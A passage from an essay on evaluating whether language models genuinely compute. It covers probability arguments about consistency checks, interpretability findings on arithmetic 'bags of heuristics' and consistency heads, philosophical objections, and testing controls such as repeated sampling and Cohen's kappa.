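The solver is about 210 times as likely as the guesser to pass all 20 (0.98²⁰ ÷ 0.75²⁰), but only two thirds as likely as the ranking heuristic.

If the tester considered the three explanations equally likely beforehand, 20 passes raise the probability that the model is a solver from 33% to only 40%. The probability of the ranking heuristic rises to 60%, and the guesser is almost ruled out. After 100 passes without a loop, the solver's probability falls to about 12%, because a solver would probably have slipped and produced a loop by then.

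A single loop in 20 triples is still about 13 times as likely from the solver as from the guesser, and it rules out a flawless ranking. In this example, one failure is therefore better evidence for valid computation than none. But real heuristics also make mistakes, and counting loops could not distinguish the solver from a heuristic that erred as often, because both would produce equally many loops.

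Checking whether the answers are correct can distinguish the solver from the ranking heuristic. Suppose the heuristic gets all three comparisons right in 60% of triples. The solver, which gets each comparison right 98% of the time, does so in 94% (0.98³). The chance of getting every comparison right in all 20 triples is about 30% for the solver and 0.004% for the heuristic, a ratio of roughly 8,000 to 1. A consistency check can rule out guessing, but an answer key is needed to detect a ranking that is consistent and wrong.

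The figure of 210 also depends on the triples being independent. Six items form 20 triples, but these share only 15 comparisons. A guesser's answers form a single order with probability 6! ÷ 2¹⁵, or 2.2%, which is seven times the chance of passing 20 independent triples. A solver that is right on 98% of comparisons produces a single order 82% of the time. The ratio of the solver's chance to the guesser's therefore falls to about 37, so reusing a few items gives much weaker evidence than the same number of independent triples.

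### Sums from many narrow rules

Different methods can give the same answers, so some researchers have looked inside the model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in one step, without a chain of thought. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

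In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's ability. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded to odd or even numbers, to remainders or to particular digits. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

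Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. But a method made of narrow rules can still be valid. Suppose one rule puts the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 180, another gives its last digit as 8, and a third gives a remainder of 2 on division by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder. A complete set of such rules would find every answer up to some limit.

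Llama3-8B's set is incomplete in this sense, since the model makes mistakes even when results are below 1,000. The relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on problems the model got wrong than on problems it got right. This mechanism could pass many consistency checks on familiar numbers without working for subtraction in general.

The finding may not extend to every model. Llama3-8B processes a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to calculate digit by digit as people do. The researchers also defined the patterns they looked for, so they could have missed others. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that other studies have found more structured, digit-by-digit processing, and that no single account yet explains all the results. A model that writes out its working could also follow a valid method in the text while using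 narrow rules for each small step.

Naganna and colleagues later found that models use many of these neurons whether a calculation is written in symbols, code or words. When a model solved a calculation in code or words but failed it in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

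The researchers conclude that the failures came from how the wording activated a shared mechanism, not from a separate, weaker one. But the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying it may have supplied a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The experiment shows that different wordings share the last stage of the process, but it doesn't show where the original fault occurred.

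### Calculating in one place and checking in another

Suppose a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. A reader can reject it without doing the sum, because 16 and 13 do not match. If it instead concludes that she has 16 apples, the reader has to add 5 and 8 to find the error.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on both kinds of solution, each paired with a correct version. The models could often detect an error that appeared in only one of the two places. When the error appeared in both, all four models struggled. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged 12.4% of these pairs correctly, usually accepting the wrong solution as valid. Yet all four models gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sum themselves.

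The researchers traced the checking to a few components in the models' middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These mainly detect whether the digits of the two stated numbers match. The model's own sum becomes available only in higher layers, after this comparison. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

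This result weakens both arguments. Accepting 5 + 8 = 16 does not show that a model cannot add 5 and 8. A model may also approve a correct solution by matching the digits, without redoing the sum. A forward-backward test is less exposed to this problem because the model has to produce a number that the question does not contain.

The experiment covered only sums of single digits and models with fewer than four billion parameters. Written reasoning may also close the gap, because when a model writes out a recalculation, the result goes back into its first layer as text, much as the copied activity did.

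### Whether behavior can be enough

Judging a model's computation by its behavior is most justified when the problems are too numerous to memorize and too varied for shortcuts. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many for any model to store their products. If a model gives the exact product for thousands of random pairs, luck can't plausibly explain it, and neither can a rule of thumb that gets only the size or the last digits right. Whatever method the model uses, it must give the same results as multiplication for nearly all such pairs.

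Philosophers have made similar arguments. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that heuristics do not explain success that would hold up across a wide range of circumstances. *Language and Thought* (2025) sets aside the dispute over what the real mark of a mind is and credits language models with strong general reasoning because of what they can do.

The opposing case is that very different systems can behave identically. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) rejects the inference from good output to cognitive competence in the human sense on this basis, and proposes building plainly non-cognitive systems that match a model's scores. The objection is sound against claims that a model thinks as people do, but genuine computation requires only a valid procedure, and two systems can use different valid procedures for the same task.

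*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) applies more directly to mathematics. It argues that a model can be relied on beyond its training data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the rule behind the data, and that a close approximation is not enough. For example, a common type of neural network trained on x² for values between −3 and 3 fits the curve with short straight lines, then continues in a straight line outside that range. If it keeps the curve's slope at 3, it predicts 27 for x = 6, where the right answer is 36. The same kind of network can learn the absolute value of x and extend it correctly, because that function consists of straight lines.

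The network's error does show up in its answers, though, once someone tests it beyond 3. The example therefore supports testing outside the familiar range more than it supports giving up on behavior as evidence.

Part of the objection still holds, because a finite set of tests cannot cover every case. Behavior alone therefore cannot provide proof, but the same limit applies to people and pocket calculators, which we still have good reason to trust.

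We trust people after fewer tests than language models because we know how people tend to go wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways. Ten well-chosen questions may show whether a student understands fractions, since teachers know the usual misconceptions. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so the same ten correct answers are weaker evidence that a model understands fractions.

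*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) goes further and argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks do. If that is right, neither passing nor failing a consistency check is evidence about whether a model reasons. But the result would still be evidence about whether the model's method gives the right answer to every problem of a given kind.

### Controls that strengthen an inference

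Repeated sampling distinguishes random slips from stable faults. A solver that slips independently on 2% of comparisons will get a given comparison wrong three times in a row only once in 125,000 cases, whereas a solver with a faulty rule will give the same wrong answer every time. Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting questions four times without rewording them and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong contradictions between rewordings.

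Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot reveal an error it makes every time, but asking a different model may. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

New problems reduce the risk that the answers were in the model's training data. Changing only the numbers is not enough if the model was trained on the same type of problem, so the tester should also vary the length and wording.

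In Jiang and Zhai's experiments, reinforcement learning on other relations raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on "in front of" from 55.6% to 81.2%. This gain alone doesn't show that the model learned a general skill, because with 256 people or more, its answers to the two wordings agreed less often than its overall preference for "yes" or "no" would predict. Testers can also search deliberately for failures, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions, which is a harder test for a model than random questions.

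Matching difficulty matters most in forward-backward tests. A gap between forward and backward accuracy is informative only if the model does better on ordinary problems than on backward problems that need the same operations. Matched questions also need the same time or token limit, because stopping a search or chain of thought early can be enough to produce contradictions.

Scoring correctness together with consistency guards against shared errors. The most useful figure is the share of problem sets on which every answer is correct. When a tester has no answer key and can report only agreement, it helps to subtract what a simple preference for one word would produce. If a model answers "yes" to a share q of the questions, two unrelated answers agree with probability

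e = q² + (1 − q)².

Jiang and Zhai therefore report

κ = (observed agreement − e) ÷ (1 − e),

which is 0 when the agreement is no better than this and 1 when it is perfect. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time reaches 82% agreement without reading the questions, and its κ is 0. Qwen3.5-9B agreed with itself on 75.3% of problems with eight people, but across all lengths its average κ was 0.00.

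The score must also include questions the model did not answer. In the chess tests by Hu and colleagues, averaging only the pairs where the model gave two ordinary scores would have covered between 32 and 366 of the 500 rotated pairs, depending on the model. It would have left out most failures by the models that refused most often.
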